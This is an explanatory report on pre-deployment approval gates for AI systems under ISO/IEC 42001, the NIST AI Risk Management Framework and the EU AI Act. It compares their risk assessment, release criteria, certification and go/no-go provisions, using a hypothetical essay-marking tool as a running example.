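# Approval before deployment under ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act

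## What is an approval gate, and what kind of document is each framework?

An approval gate is a decision point that an AI system may pass only after an authorised person or body has judged evidence against criteria. The best-known gate comes just before deployment, when the system begins to affect people other than those who built it. Some organisations set up gates voluntarily, and the law now requires one for certain systems.

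ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard on how organisations manage AI. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The AI Act is a European Union regulation and the only one of the three that is law.

The idea of a gate predates all three frameworks. Systems engineers, who plan and build complex systems such as aircraft, use the term "decision gate". SEBoK's *Decision Gate (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the profession's online body of knowledge, defines it as an approval event with entry and exit criteria, and work continues past it only if the decision-makers agree. By that definition, even a meeting where senior managers hear the test results is not a gate if the release goes ahead whatever they think.

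### The six parts of a gate

A full description of an approval gate covers what triggers it, what evidence it requires, what criterion applies, who decides, what happens if approval is refused, and what record is kept.

For example, a public library might have an app for reserving books. The gate is triggered when the developers mark a new version ready for release. The library requires three kinds of evidence: the results of the automatic tests, a list of known bugs and comments from five volunteers who tried the app on their own phones. It also has release criteria, which are conditions that an organisation sets in advance and a system must meet before deployment. The library set its criteria the year before. Every test of the reservation function must pass, and no known bug may lose a reader's data. The head of digital services, who wrote none of the code, decides whether to approve the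 release. One volunteer has noticed that reservations vanish if the phone has no signal, so the head refuses. The old version stays in use, and the developers have to fix the fault and resubmit the new one. The release log records the version number, date, evidence, decision, reason and name of the person who decided.

The library needed each of these parts. If it had not set a criterion beforehand, the head of digital services would have had to decide on release day, perhaps after the launch had been announced, whether losing a few reservations mattered. Without the log, nobody could check a year later whether the repaired version went through the gate.

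A refusal can take several forms. *Life Cycle Stages* (Yokell, Endler and Roedler) lists five possible outcomes of a decision gate: begin another stage, continue the present one, go back to a different stage, pause, or terminate the work. It also allows for a project to meet a criterion before the decision, at the same time, afterwards, or never, so decision-makers may approve one on the promise that it will meet the criterion later. Passing a gate is therefore weak evidence about a system. An outsider needs the record to see whether the system met the criterion or somebody waived it.

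### Where gates stand in the life cycle

*Information technology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), whose vocabulary ISO/IEC 42001 relies on, defines a system's life cycle as its whole evolution from conception to retirement. Its names for the stages differ slightly from those in the table below, but the order is much the same. The right-hand column gives examples of decisions that could be made at each stage's gate.

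| Stage | What happens | What a gate could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | People set out the need, the requirements and the risks | Whether to build an AI system, a conventional one or nothing |
| Design | The team plans the system and chooses its data | Whether the plan fits the requirements |
| Development | Engineers prepare the data and train the model | Whether the model is ready for formal testing |
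| Testing | Testers compare the system with its specification and its intended use | Whether the results meet the release criteria |
| Deployment | The organisation moves the system into real use | Whether the system may reach its users |
| Operation | People rely on the system while staff monitor it | Whether a changed system may stay in use |
| Retirement | Staff archive the system or dispose of it | Whether it is safe to switch the system off |

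Not every stage in the table needs a gate. ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), prescribes no particular life cycle and notes only that stages can have entry and exit criteria. It does treat the choice between an AI system and a traditional one as the result of the first stage. The work also doesn't always follow the order of the table. A team may return to design after disappointing tests, and it may repeat development and deployment many times to fix bugs and issue updates.

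Approval gates are not a guarantee even for ordinary software, and ISO/IEC 5338 gives several reasons why they are harder to rely on for AI. A model that learns from data makes probabilistic decisions, some of which will be wrong, and formal tests of its correctness have inherent limits. Its performance can also decay without any change to the model, because the incoming data may change (data drift) or the world may change so that the desired answer is different (concept drift). Approval in March is therefore poor evidence about the system in December unless someone keeps testing it after deployment. Different organisations may also supply the data, the model and the finished service, so the one that decides on release may have only part of the evidence.

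### Verification and validation

At the testing stage, verification means checking whether the system matches its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves its intended use. NIST takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000:2015, a quality management vocabulary, which refers to objective evidence that a system fulfils "the requirements for a specific intended use or application".

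Suppose a company builds a tool that marks school essays. The specification requires it to come within one mark of a human examiner on 95 per cent of a fixed set of test essays, and it does, so it passes verification. But the test essays were all written by pupils in their first language, and the school that wants the tool has many pupils who learned the language two years ago. If the tool marks those pupils too harshly, it fails validation for that school, even though it still meets the specification. The tool would nevertheless pass an approval gate that required only evidence of verification.

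The term "validation data" can be misleading. In machine learning, it usually means the data that developers use to compare candidate models, while "test data" means the separate data on which they assess the final one. ISO/IEC 22989 makes this distinction, and the AI Act makes a similar one. Good results on validation data therefore do not show that a system suits its intended use, and may show only which of several models performed best.

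NIST's *Appendix A*, which describes the tasks of the people who build and run AI systems, says that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it. The word "ideally" leaves room for small teams to use the same people for both.

### Three kinds of document

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard for organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), defines a management system as the connected elements an organisation uses to establish its policies and objectives, and the processes to achieve them. The standard therefore covers the organisation and its processes. Adoption is voluntary unless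 a customer or regulator requires it, and an organisation that adopts the standard can ask an outside auditor to certify that it conforms.

NIST's framework is voluntary guidance. NIST released it on 26 January 2023 after several public drafts and workshops, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The framework is for what NIST calls AI actors, the organisations and individuals with an active part in a system's life cycle. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of the framework, which NIST is now revising, groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Users may pick the parts that suit their needs and resources, and the listed actions "do not constitute a checklist". NIST issues no certificate for following them. An organisation that claims to follow the framework may have adopted all of it or only a few pages.

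The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a product law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. They amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. The Act applies to everyone in the supply chain, from the makers of AI systems to importers, distributors and the organisations that use them. According to INNOQ's *Article 99*, a technology consultancy's plain-language guide, fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of other obligations, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for false information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for most companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

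### Whom and what the EU law covers

*Article 3* of the Artificial Intelligence Act defines two roles that recur throughout the Act, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. In the essay example, the company is the provider and the school is the deployer. A bank is both if it builds a credit-scoring tool, puts it into service under its own name and uses it on its customers.

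"Placing on the market" means making a system available in the Union for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying it for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use. The EU gate applies at these two points, and only to high-risk AI systems, which the Act subjects to conformity assessment because of their use or their role in a regulated product. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives as examples software that scores exams or sorts job applications, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the duties for such systems start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

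Conformity assessment is the procedure that establishes whether a high-risk AI system meets the legal requirements. The definition does not specify who carries it out. In some cases the provider does so itself under Annex VI of the Act, a procedure called internal control. In other cases a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, carries out the assessment. After a successful assessment, the provider affixes the CE marking to declare that the system conforms.

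A harmonised standard can make the assessment easier. It is a European standard, written at the Commission's request, that gives a presumption of conformity once its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it can then expect the authorities to treat its system as compliant on the points the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise. An international standard does not get this status automatically.

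The assessment can also lapse after a substantial modification, which is a change made after release that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The maker of the essay tool can retrain it every summer without losing the assessment if the assessment foresaw the retraining, but the assessment would no longer apply if the company started selling the tool to universities to rank applicants, because that changes its intended purpose.

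### Certifying an organisation and assessing a product

Certification is an independent body's written statement that something meets a standard. Under a management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor certifies an organisation's processes and does not approve a particular AI system. The maker of the essay tool could hold such a certificate, follow all its own procedures and still sell a tool that marks some pupils unfairly, because it set its own limits on acceptable risk too loosely. The certificate may not even cover the whole company, since ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation decide which parts its management system covers. Conformity assessment under the AI Act applies to one system and its intended purpose, so a provider may pass it with one product and fail with the next.

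Accreditation is confirmation by an authoritative body that a certifier is competent. In Britain, for example, BSI Group certifies companies, and the national accreditation body, UKAS, checks certifiers such as BSI. Under the EU AI Act, a national notifying authority similarly assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. The two arrangements are separate, so being accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 does not make a certifier a notified body.

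The documents also define "risk" differently. In ISO/IEC 42001 it is the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, and an organisation looks among other things for risks to its own objectives. In the Artificial Intelligence Act it is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Deciding at a gate whether the risk is acceptable can therefore mean different things under the two documents. The same ambiguity applies to residual risk, which is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. If the school has a teacher re-mark every borderline essay, the residual risk is whatever unfair marking remains. An impact assessment, a documented study of how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society, brings the focus back to people outside the organisation.

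None of the three documents uses "approval gate" as its organising term. ISO/IEC 42001 has designated managers approve a risk treatment plan and accept the residual risks, NIST's Core has an "initial go/no-go decision", and the AI Act has conformity assessment. Searching the texts for the term will therefore miss most of the gates. The six questions are a better way to identify gates by their function, though not every provision covers all six. For example, a text may name the person who decides without specifying what happens after a refusal.

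## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require before an AI system is released?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. Managers must approve the plan for treating those risks and accept whatever risk remains. The standard also contains a control under which a system must meet certain requirements before deployment. No clause sets a numerical threshold, and an organisation may leave the control out if it can justify doing so.

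How binding each part of ISO/IEC 42001 is depends on its wording. In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Clauses 4 to 10 use "shall", and an organisation has to meet all the requirements in them to conform. Annex A lists 38 controls, or measures that maintain or change a risk. These also use "shall", but the organisation chooses which ones to apply. Annex B explains how to put each control into practice and almost always uses "should".

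The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national edition of ISO/IEC 42001. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved the ISO/IEC text without changes in March 2026, but that approval alone does not give it legal effect under the AI Act.

### Risk assessment

Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. Clause 6.1.2 requires a process for assessing risks against these criteria. Assessors identify the risks, analyse the possible consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimate the likelihood where they can, and give each risk a level. They compare the levels with the criteria and decide which risks to treat first. The process must be repeatable, so that successive assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable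 results".

The company with the essay-marking tool might require that the tool mark no group of pupils more than half a mark lower, on average, than human examiners do. If its assessors then find that pupils who learned the language recently lose a mark and a half, the company has to treat the risk. Clause 6.1.1 also allows a limit of two marks, under which the same finding would be acceptable.

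Under clause 6.1.2, assessors first look for risks that help or hinder the organisation's own AI objectives, and consider harm to other people later, when they analyse the consequences. A company with no fairness objective could therefore overlook unfair marking at the start. Annex B recommends that a company with a fairness objective build it into its requirements, data, training and testing, but the company decides whether to have one.

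### Management's approval of the plan and the residual risks

Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment. The organisation chooses how to deal with each risk, determines the controls it needs, and compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. It then writes a risk treatment plan and "shall obtain approval from the designated management" for the plan and for accepting the residual risks. Apart from the routine approval of documents, this is the only approval that clauses 4 to 10 require.

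For the essay tool, the company's head of product might approve a plan to have teachers re-mark borderline essays, and accept the unfairness that remains.

This comes close to an approval gate. Managers have the assessment and the plan as evidence, they can compare the residual risks with criteria set earlier, and the organisation must keep records of the process. But the clause does not tie the approval to a particular release or require it before deployment. A note to clause 6.1.1 also allows an organisation with several AI systems to consider them in groups, so one approval might cover several products.

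Nor does the clause require the approver to be independent of the project. A company could designate the manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. (The standard does require impartiality of internal auditors, who check the management system at planned intervals.)

The clause also does not cover what happens if approval is refused. A company that released the system without approval would no longer conform to the standard, and clause 10.2 would require it to correct the failure and deal with the consequences. That could mean withdrawing the system or simply obtaining the approval after release.

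### Impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 requires the organisation to have a process for assessing the impact of its AI systems. Each assessment must cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of the technical and social setting and the applicable jurisdictions. The organisation must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment.

The company therefore has to do the impact assessment before it can complete the risk assessment, even though the impact assessment's clause has a later number. According to the standard's introduction, the requirements don't have to be implemented in the order they are listed. The link between the two assessments also partly makes up for the narrow starting point of clause 6.1.2, because it brings harm to outsiders into the risk assessment even if the company has no objective about such harm.

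The guidance in Annex B recommends asking whether the system affects people's legal position, life opportunities, well-being or human rights, and considering groups with particular needs, such as children and workers. It also recommends deciding who performs the impact assessment and whether the result can "trigger reviews and approvals". Under the binding clauses, an organisation that finds serious potential harm must record the finding and consider it, but nobody has to approve the impact assessment itself.

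ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42005, offers guidance on how to perform impact assessments and when in the life cycle to do so. It has separate clauses on timing, responsibilities, thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, an approval process, and monitoring and review. The approval clause is less than a page long, but it makes approval of the assessment a separate step.

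Thresholds are useful because an organisation can set them before any project is under pressure to launch. The essay company might decide that any use affecting a pupil's final grade is sensitive and needs a director's approval, but that use for classroom practice does not. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), the document also includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an assessment template. An organisation can still be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 without following any of ISO/IEC 42005.

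### When the organisation has to carry out these assessments

Clause 8 is about using the processes set up under clause 6. Under clause 8.1 the organisation must implement the controls it has chosen, monitor whether they work, control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. It must also control relevant products and services from outside suppliers, such as a model that another company trained.

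Clause 8.2 requires risk assessments at planned intervals, or when significant changes "are proposed or occur". Clause 8.4 has the same rule for impact assessments, but mentions only proposed changes. Suppose a school using the essay tool merges with another and suddenly has many more pupils who are new to the language. Nobody at the company proposed this change. Read literally, the standard requires a new risk assessment if the change is significant, but the impact assessment can wait until its next planned date. This may just be loose drafting, since two controls in Annex A cover impacts throughout the life cycle.

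Neither clause lists release as a trigger for an assessment. A company that assesses its systems every January and launches a new system in September would have to argue that the January assessment covered it, or treat the launch as a significant change. An auditor would probably expect one or the other, because clause 6.1.4 requires the assessment to cover the consequences of deployment.

The standard does not define "significant". Annex B suggests looking for significant changes in the purpose and context of use, the complexity of the technology, the level of automation and the sensitivity of the data. If the essay tool went from suggesting marks to teachers to issuing them directly, the level of automation would change even if the model did not. Annex B also recommends monitoring for drift, which may show that a model needs retraining, and considering whether unforeseen uses are appropriate.

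Clause 8.3 also requires the organisation to verify that its treatment plan works and to revise it if it does not. For example, the teachers who re-mark borderline essays might never see the worst errors, because the tool marks some pupils so harshly that their essays fall well below the borderline. The company would then have to repeat the treatment process, which on a natural reading includes getting management's approval again.

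### The life-cycle controls in Annex A

The controls most relevant to a release are in part A.6 of Annex A. The table shows what an organisation must do once it has chosen a control and, separately, what Annex B recommends.

| Control | The organisation shall | Annex B: the organisation should |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.1.3, processes for responsible design and development | Define and document the processes | Consider release criteria, sign-offs at various stages, change control, testing, human oversight and the timing of impact assessments |
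| A.6.2.2, requirements and specification | Specify and document requirements for new systems and material enhancements | Record why it is developing the system, and revisit the requirements if the system cannot operate as intended |
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Define and document the measures, and specify criteria for their use | Select suitable test data, set evaluation criteria and evaluate the system against them |
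| A.6.2.5, deployment | Document a deployment plan and ensure that the system meets appropriate requirements first | Set release criteria, which can include tests, performance metrics, user testing and management sign-off |

A.6.1.3 requires the organisation to have documented processes for design and development. Release criteria, "approvals and sign-offs necessary at various stages" and change control appear only in Annex B, as things to consider. Annex B does not specify the stages or who should sign, and it does not explain change control. The binding rule on changes is therefore still the short one in clause 8.1.

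Control A.6.2.2 applies at the beginning of a project and again whenever the organisation makes a material enhancement. Annex B recommends recording whether the system is being developed because of a business case, a customer's request or government policy, and how the team can train the model and obtain the data. It also recommends revisiting the requirements if, for example, the system turns out to be too expensive to develop. A project could well end at that point, though the control does not require anyone to decide whether it should continue.

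A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define its verification and validation measures and specify "criteria for their use", which most naturally means criteria for when and how to apply the tests. The pass marks come from Annex B, which recommends setting release criteria and acceptable error rates. Annex B also recommends test data that represent the intended domain of use, which for the essay tool would mean including essays by pupils who learned the language recently. It further recommends checking whether people who rely on the system's outputs, or are subject to decisions based on them, can interpret those outputs adequately.

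The guidance also allows an organisation to document acceptable reasons for a system to miss its minimum performance, such as blurred images or background noise. The organisation should then document how it will deal with the poor results.

If a system cannot meet the documented criteria, Annex B recommends that the organisation reconsider or manage deficiencies in the system's intended use, its performance requirements and how the organisation addresses the effects on people. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), a certification body's audit-preparation checklist, paraphrases this as reassessing the intended use, adjusting performance standards and mitigating any impacts. Narrowing the use may be sensible. For example, the company could sell the essay tool only to schools whose pupils resemble those in its tests. But the organisation may also lower the standard until the system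 passes, and the guidance does not recommend delaying the release in the meantime.

Control A.6.2.5 comes closest to a deployment gate. The organisation must "ensure that appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment", and it decides which requirements are appropriate. Annex B recommends a set of release criteria, which can include passing the tests, meeting performance metrics, completing user testing and obtaining management's approval. It also recommends planning for differences between the environments where the system is built and where it runs, and considering whether components will be deployed separately. For example, a company may replace the model without changing the software around it, and a release process that covers only new software versions would miss that change.

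### Why there is no pass mark

Annex B comes closest to a numerical requirement when it mentions the F1 score, a common measure of how well a system picks out the right cases. The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the system's flags that were correct and recall is the share of the cases it should have flagged that it did flag.

Suppose the essay tool also flags essays that need a teacher's attention. In a test set, 100 essays need it. The tool flags 80 essays, and 60 of those are among the 100. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and the F1 score is about 0.67. The tool passes if the company requires an F1 score of at least 0.65, but fails if the minimum is 0.7. The standard allows the company to set either minimum or choose a different measure. Recall alone might be better if missing an essay does more harm than flagging one unnecessarily.

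Annex B suggests that an organisation setting the value should consider experts' recommendations and what people expect given existing practice without AI, so the essay company could find out how many of the 100 essays an experienced teacher would spot. The University of Edinburgh's teaching document *Implementation of 42001* notes that the life-cycle controls place requirements on the process but "leave many details undefined", and that standards become more prescriptive as their domain becomes more specialised. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for any organisation in any sector, and could hardly set one error rate for both essay marking and medical diagnosis. Conformity therefore reveals little about how demanding an organisation's release criteria are.

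### The Statement of Applicability

The introduction to Annex A states that organisations do not have to use all of its controls and can design their own. Under clause 6.1.3, they must produce a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An organisation can justify excluding a control on the grounds that its risk assessment did not find the control necessary and no law or other external requirement demands it. It can also exclude a control for one AI system and keep it for the others.

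Organisations have even more freedom with Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls. They must consider this guidance, but they do not have to explain in the Statement of Applicability why they did or did not follow it. A company can therefore adopt A.6.2.5 but decide against management sign-off for releases, without giving a reason in the Statement.

Organisations could conform in very different ways. The essay company might adopt A.6.2.5 and either have a director approve every release or let its engineers release any version that passes the automatic tests. A school that only buys AI tools might exclude the controls on design and development because it does neither. It could use A.9.2, which covers processes for responsible use. The guidance for A.9.2 lists "required approvals" among the considerations when deciding whether to use a system.

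ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not strictly require a deployment gate. It requires managers to accept the residual risks and the organisation to adopt control A.6.2.5 or justify leaving it out. A developer would struggle to persuade an auditor that its systems need not meet any requirements before deployment, so most will probably adopt the control or an equivalent of their own. Once they have, clause 8.1 makes it binding. But the organisation's own rules determine whether a named person must approve each release and can refuse.

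Summaries of the standard can obscure the difference between what Annex A requires and what Annex B recommends. ISOQAR's checklist, for example, lists release criteria and "necessary approvals" beside control number A.6.2.5 without separating the two. ISOQAR warns that the checklist has no official standing and that ticking every box does not guarantee certification.

### What a certification audit examines

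ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides the initial audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and inspect records to check whether the management system works as the documents describe. For ISO/IEC 42001, those records would include risk assessments, the approved treatment plan, the Statement of Applicability and the results of internal audits.

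The auditors work from samples. If the essay company has twelve AI systems, they might follow three of them from the first requirements to deployment, and they could overlook a missing approval for one of the other nine. They also do not normally test the models themselves. Without marking any essays, an auditor can check that the company set a limit of half a mark, measured the tool against it and recorded the result.

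After certification, an organisation needs a surveillance audit at least once a year and a full recertification audit every three years. A company may release several versions of a system between audits, so an outside auditor might see the records of a release months later, if at all. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an organisation must correct major failures to conform before it can receive a certificate, but the certifier can accept a plan to correct minor ones.

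ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in July 2025, added requirements for auditors of AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and aims to make certifiers competent, consistent and reliable. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links its specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff to the newness of this certification market. Certifiers had been able to audit against ISO/IEC 42001 for about a year and a half before these requirements existed.

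A certificate does not show which controls an organisation excluded or what release criteria it set. To find out, a customer would need to see the Statement of Applicability and the criteria. Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so the organisation has some discretion over what to show.

### Anthropic's certificate

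Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001 for "our AI management system" (Anthropic, 2025). The certifier was Schellman Compliance, according to Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance*. Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation that it has a framework to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of its AI systems. The stated scope is therefore a management system rather than any Claude model.

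Anthropic's public descriptions are less clear about which products the management system covers. Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and refers users of its consumer products to a separate page. This does not prove that the consumer products are outside the scope. The certificate's scope statement would settle this, and the help page directs people seeking compliance documents to the company's online Trust Portal.

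Anthropic obtained its certificate about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the initial audit predated the final requirements specific to AI auditors. That audit also could not have covered the release records of later Claude models. Surveillance auditors may have examined some of those records since, but only if the models were within the scope and in the sample.

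## What does the NIST framework recommend before deployment?

The NIST framework recommends that an organisation decide at two points whether a particular AI system should go ahead, a decision that no clause of ISO/IEC 42001 calls for. Early on, the organisation makes a "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Later, under Manage 1.1, it determines whether development or deployment should proceed. The organisation sets its own threshold and chooses who decides, and no certifier checks the result.

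US federal agencies have stricter rules, because a White House memorandum requires them to test some AI systems before using them. The supervisor of national banks also published an AI framework in November 2026, but it is for bank examiners and sets no requirements for banks.

### The four functions

NIST divides each of the framework's four functions into categories, and the categories into numbered subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as documented test sets or an inventory of the organisation's AI systems.

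Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, division of responsibilities, training and attitude to risk. The other three functions can apply to a particular system. In Map, the organisation works out what the system is for, who will use it and where, and whom it could help or harm. In Measure, it tests the system and assesses the risks it found in Map. In Manage, it decides how to respond to those risks, assigns people and money to the work, and monitors the system after release.

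The company with the essay-marking tool would use Govern to decide which executive is responsible for AI risks. It would use Map to find out what kinds of school are likely to buy the tool and how a wrong mark could harm a pupil. Measure would include comparing the tool's marks with those of human examiners, and Manage would include the plan to have teachers re-mark borderline essays.

NIST expects most users to start with the Govern function and then move to Map, but it allows them to perform the functions in any order and recommends repeating them. The framework is therefore clearer about what an organisation should know before a release than about when it should gather that information. It does recommend testing systems before deployment and regularly while they operate.

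### The go/no-go decision

NIST says that by the end of Map, an organisation should know enough about the system's context to inform an initial go/no-go decision. According to Map's subcategories, this includes the system's purpose and users, the relevant laws, the expected benefits, the financial and other harm that errors could cause, the components from outside suppliers, and the likelihood and size of each effect on people. An organisation can estimate that likelihood from past uses of AI in similar settings and public incident reports, which helps if the system does not exist yet.

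Suppose the essay company learns at this stage that a third of the pupils in its target schools learned the language recently, and that it has hardly any of their essays to train on. It can collect more essays, look for different customers or drop the project, and any of these will probably be cheaper now than after a year of development. A school considering the tool can also go through Map, and may decide to hire a second teacher instead.

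However, the go/no-go decision appears in the introductory text to Map and has no numbered subcategory, so an organisation that works only through the numbered items might never make it. The text also gives no grounds for a no-go decision.

### Manage 1.1 and the evidence behind it

Under Manage 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system does what it set out to do, and separately whether to go ahead with developing or deploying it. The essay tool, for example, might save teachers as much time as the company promised and still be unfit for release because it harms some pupils.

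NIST also publishes a Playbook, an online companion with suggested actions for each subcategory. Its chapter on *Manage*, the framework's last function, describes it as standard practice to formally weigh a system's negative risks against its benefits and to determine whether AI is an appropriate solution. The suggested actions for Manage 1.1 include using test results, tracking risks and benefits over time, and examining trade-offs in real uses, but not having a named person sign the decision.

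Several other subcategories supply the evidence. The table gives the main ones, with examples of what the essay company might have ready.

| Subcategory | What NIST recommends | Example for the essay tool |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | Determine and document the organisation's risk tolerances | A limit of half a mark on the average gap between the tool and human examiners, for any group of pupils |
| Measure 1.3 | Involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both | A review by two examiners who did not work on the tool |
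| Measure 2.3 | Measure performance under conditions similar to those of deployment | Results on ordinary homework from schools like the customers' |
| Measure 2.5 | Demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results generalise | A report that the tool marks consistently, with a note that nobody tried it on university essays |
| Measure 2.6 | Demonstrate that the system is safe, that its residual negative risk is within tolerance and that it can fail safely | Evidence that the tool passes an essay to a teacher when it cannot interpret the text |
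| Manage 1.4 | Document the residual risks to buyers and end users | A notice to schools about the pupils whom the tool still marks slightly too harshly |

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. An organisation that starts with Map will set its tolerance before it has any test results, which makes it harder to choose a limit just because the system meets it. But the Playbook also recommends reviewing tolerances regularly and adjusting them based on monitoring and assessment. The essay company could use that advice to tighten its limit after complaints from schools, or to loosen the limit when the tool fails to meet it.

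NIST recommends testing under realistic conditions and warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use. It also recommends pairing any measure of accuracy with test data that represent the expected conditions, and adds that results can be broken down by segments of the data. Suppose the essay company tests its tool on 1,000 essays, 100 of them by pupils who learned the language recently. The tool marks those pupils 1.5 marks too low on average and everyone else 0.1 marks too low. The overall average error is (100 × 1.5 + 900 × 0.1) ÷ 1,000, or 0.24 marks, which is within a limit of half a mark. Breaking down the results shows that the error for recent learners is three times that limit.

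Measure 2.6 comes closest to a release criterion, since it compares the residual risk with the organisation's tolerance, but it is less clear which risks it covers. The subcategory is about safety, which NIST describes in terms of danger to life, health, property or the environment. Unfair marking fits better under Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, where NIST recommends only that the organisation evaluate the problem and document the results. If Measure 2.6 covers only safety risks, the essay company could record a serious bias and never compare it with any limit. Reading "residual negative risk" in Measure 2.6 to include bias is probably more consistent with the rest of the framework, but the wording allows either interpretation.

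Measure 1.3 allows the assessors to be colleagues of the developers, as long as they did not build the system. NIST notes that independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. However, the recommendation applies only to those who assess the system, and the head of the team that built it may still make the decision under Manage 1.1.

Measure 1.1 recommends documenting the risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure. NIST notes that being unable to measure a risk does not mean that it is either high or low, but a decision-maker who sees only the tests that the system passed could easily assume that the unmeasured risks are low.

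ISO/IEC 42001 requires managers to accept the residual risks, while Manage 1.4 of the NIST framework recommends documenting the residual risks to people outside the organisation. According to NIST, the organisation should record which risks it has accepted, transferred or barely reduced, and set up procedures for disclosing them to the system's buyers and users. It should also tell them about known limitations and the requirements for safe operation. A school with this information might decide against the essay tool even though the company approved it.

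The framework defines residual risk in two ways. The Core defines it as the sum of all unmitigated risks, while the earlier chapters use the standard definition, the risk that remains after treatment. If re-marking by teachers removes half of the unfairness, the other half is a residual risk under the standard definition. Under the Core's wording, a company could argue that it had mitigated the risk and had nothing to report, so the standard definition is safer to use.

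### Stopping when the risk is unacceptable

The framework's clearest statement about refusal is outside the Core, in section 1.2.3, on prioritising risks. If a system presents unacceptable negative risk, NIST recommends halting development and deployment "in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. It gives three examples: serious harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or there is a risk of catastrophe.

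This goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 because it specifies what should follow a refusal and covers development as well as deployment, so an organisation would stop work on a dangerous model even if it had no plans to release it. The examples also show that the organisation need not wait for harm to occur. The phrase "in a safe manner" matters for systems that people already rely on, since a hospital that abruptly switched off a tool for scheduling operations might cause more harm than the tool did.

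But the passage is advice, and the organisation judges for itself when a risk is unacceptable and when it has managed that risk "sufficiently". Section 1.2.3 also has no subcategory number, so people who work from the tables in the Core will not see it, just as they will not see the go/no-go decision.

The Playbook gives more guidance on systems already in use. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (2023), by the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), sorts the Playbook's suggested actions by theme. These include decommissioning systems that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, setting thresholds for incidents that lead to deactivation, and establishing criteria for redeploying updated components. An organisation that did all of these would have a check before a system returns to service as well as before its original release. EPIC also lists documenting the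 basis for decisions about trade-offs between risks, opportunities and the characteristics of a trustworthy system. This is the closest the Playbook comes to recommending a record of the decision to proceed.

### Why NIST leaves the threshold and the decision to the organisation

NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that people should use their own judgement to choose metrics and exact thresholds, mainly because acceptable risk depends on the application and its context. For the same reason, ISO/IEC 42001 could hardly set a pass mark.

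A threshold from a respected federal agency could also give false reassurance, because experts do not agree on robust ways to measure many AI risks, and NIST warns that people can game measurements or oversimplify them. Tolerances change as systems and social norms do, so a number published in January 2023 might well be out of date by now. NIST advises organisations to follow the risk criteria that already exist in their sector or profession, and to define a reasonable tolerance of their own only where there are none.

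The main argument against letting an organisation set its own risk limit is that it gains from releasing the system while other people bear much of the risk. NIST notes that residual risk directly affects end users and communities. As under ISO/IEC 42001, a company with a very loose limit could truthfully say it followed the framework. NIST also concedes that using the framework will not by itself provide the right incentives, and that effective risk management depends on commitment from senior managers. An organisation can produce the same documents without that commitment.

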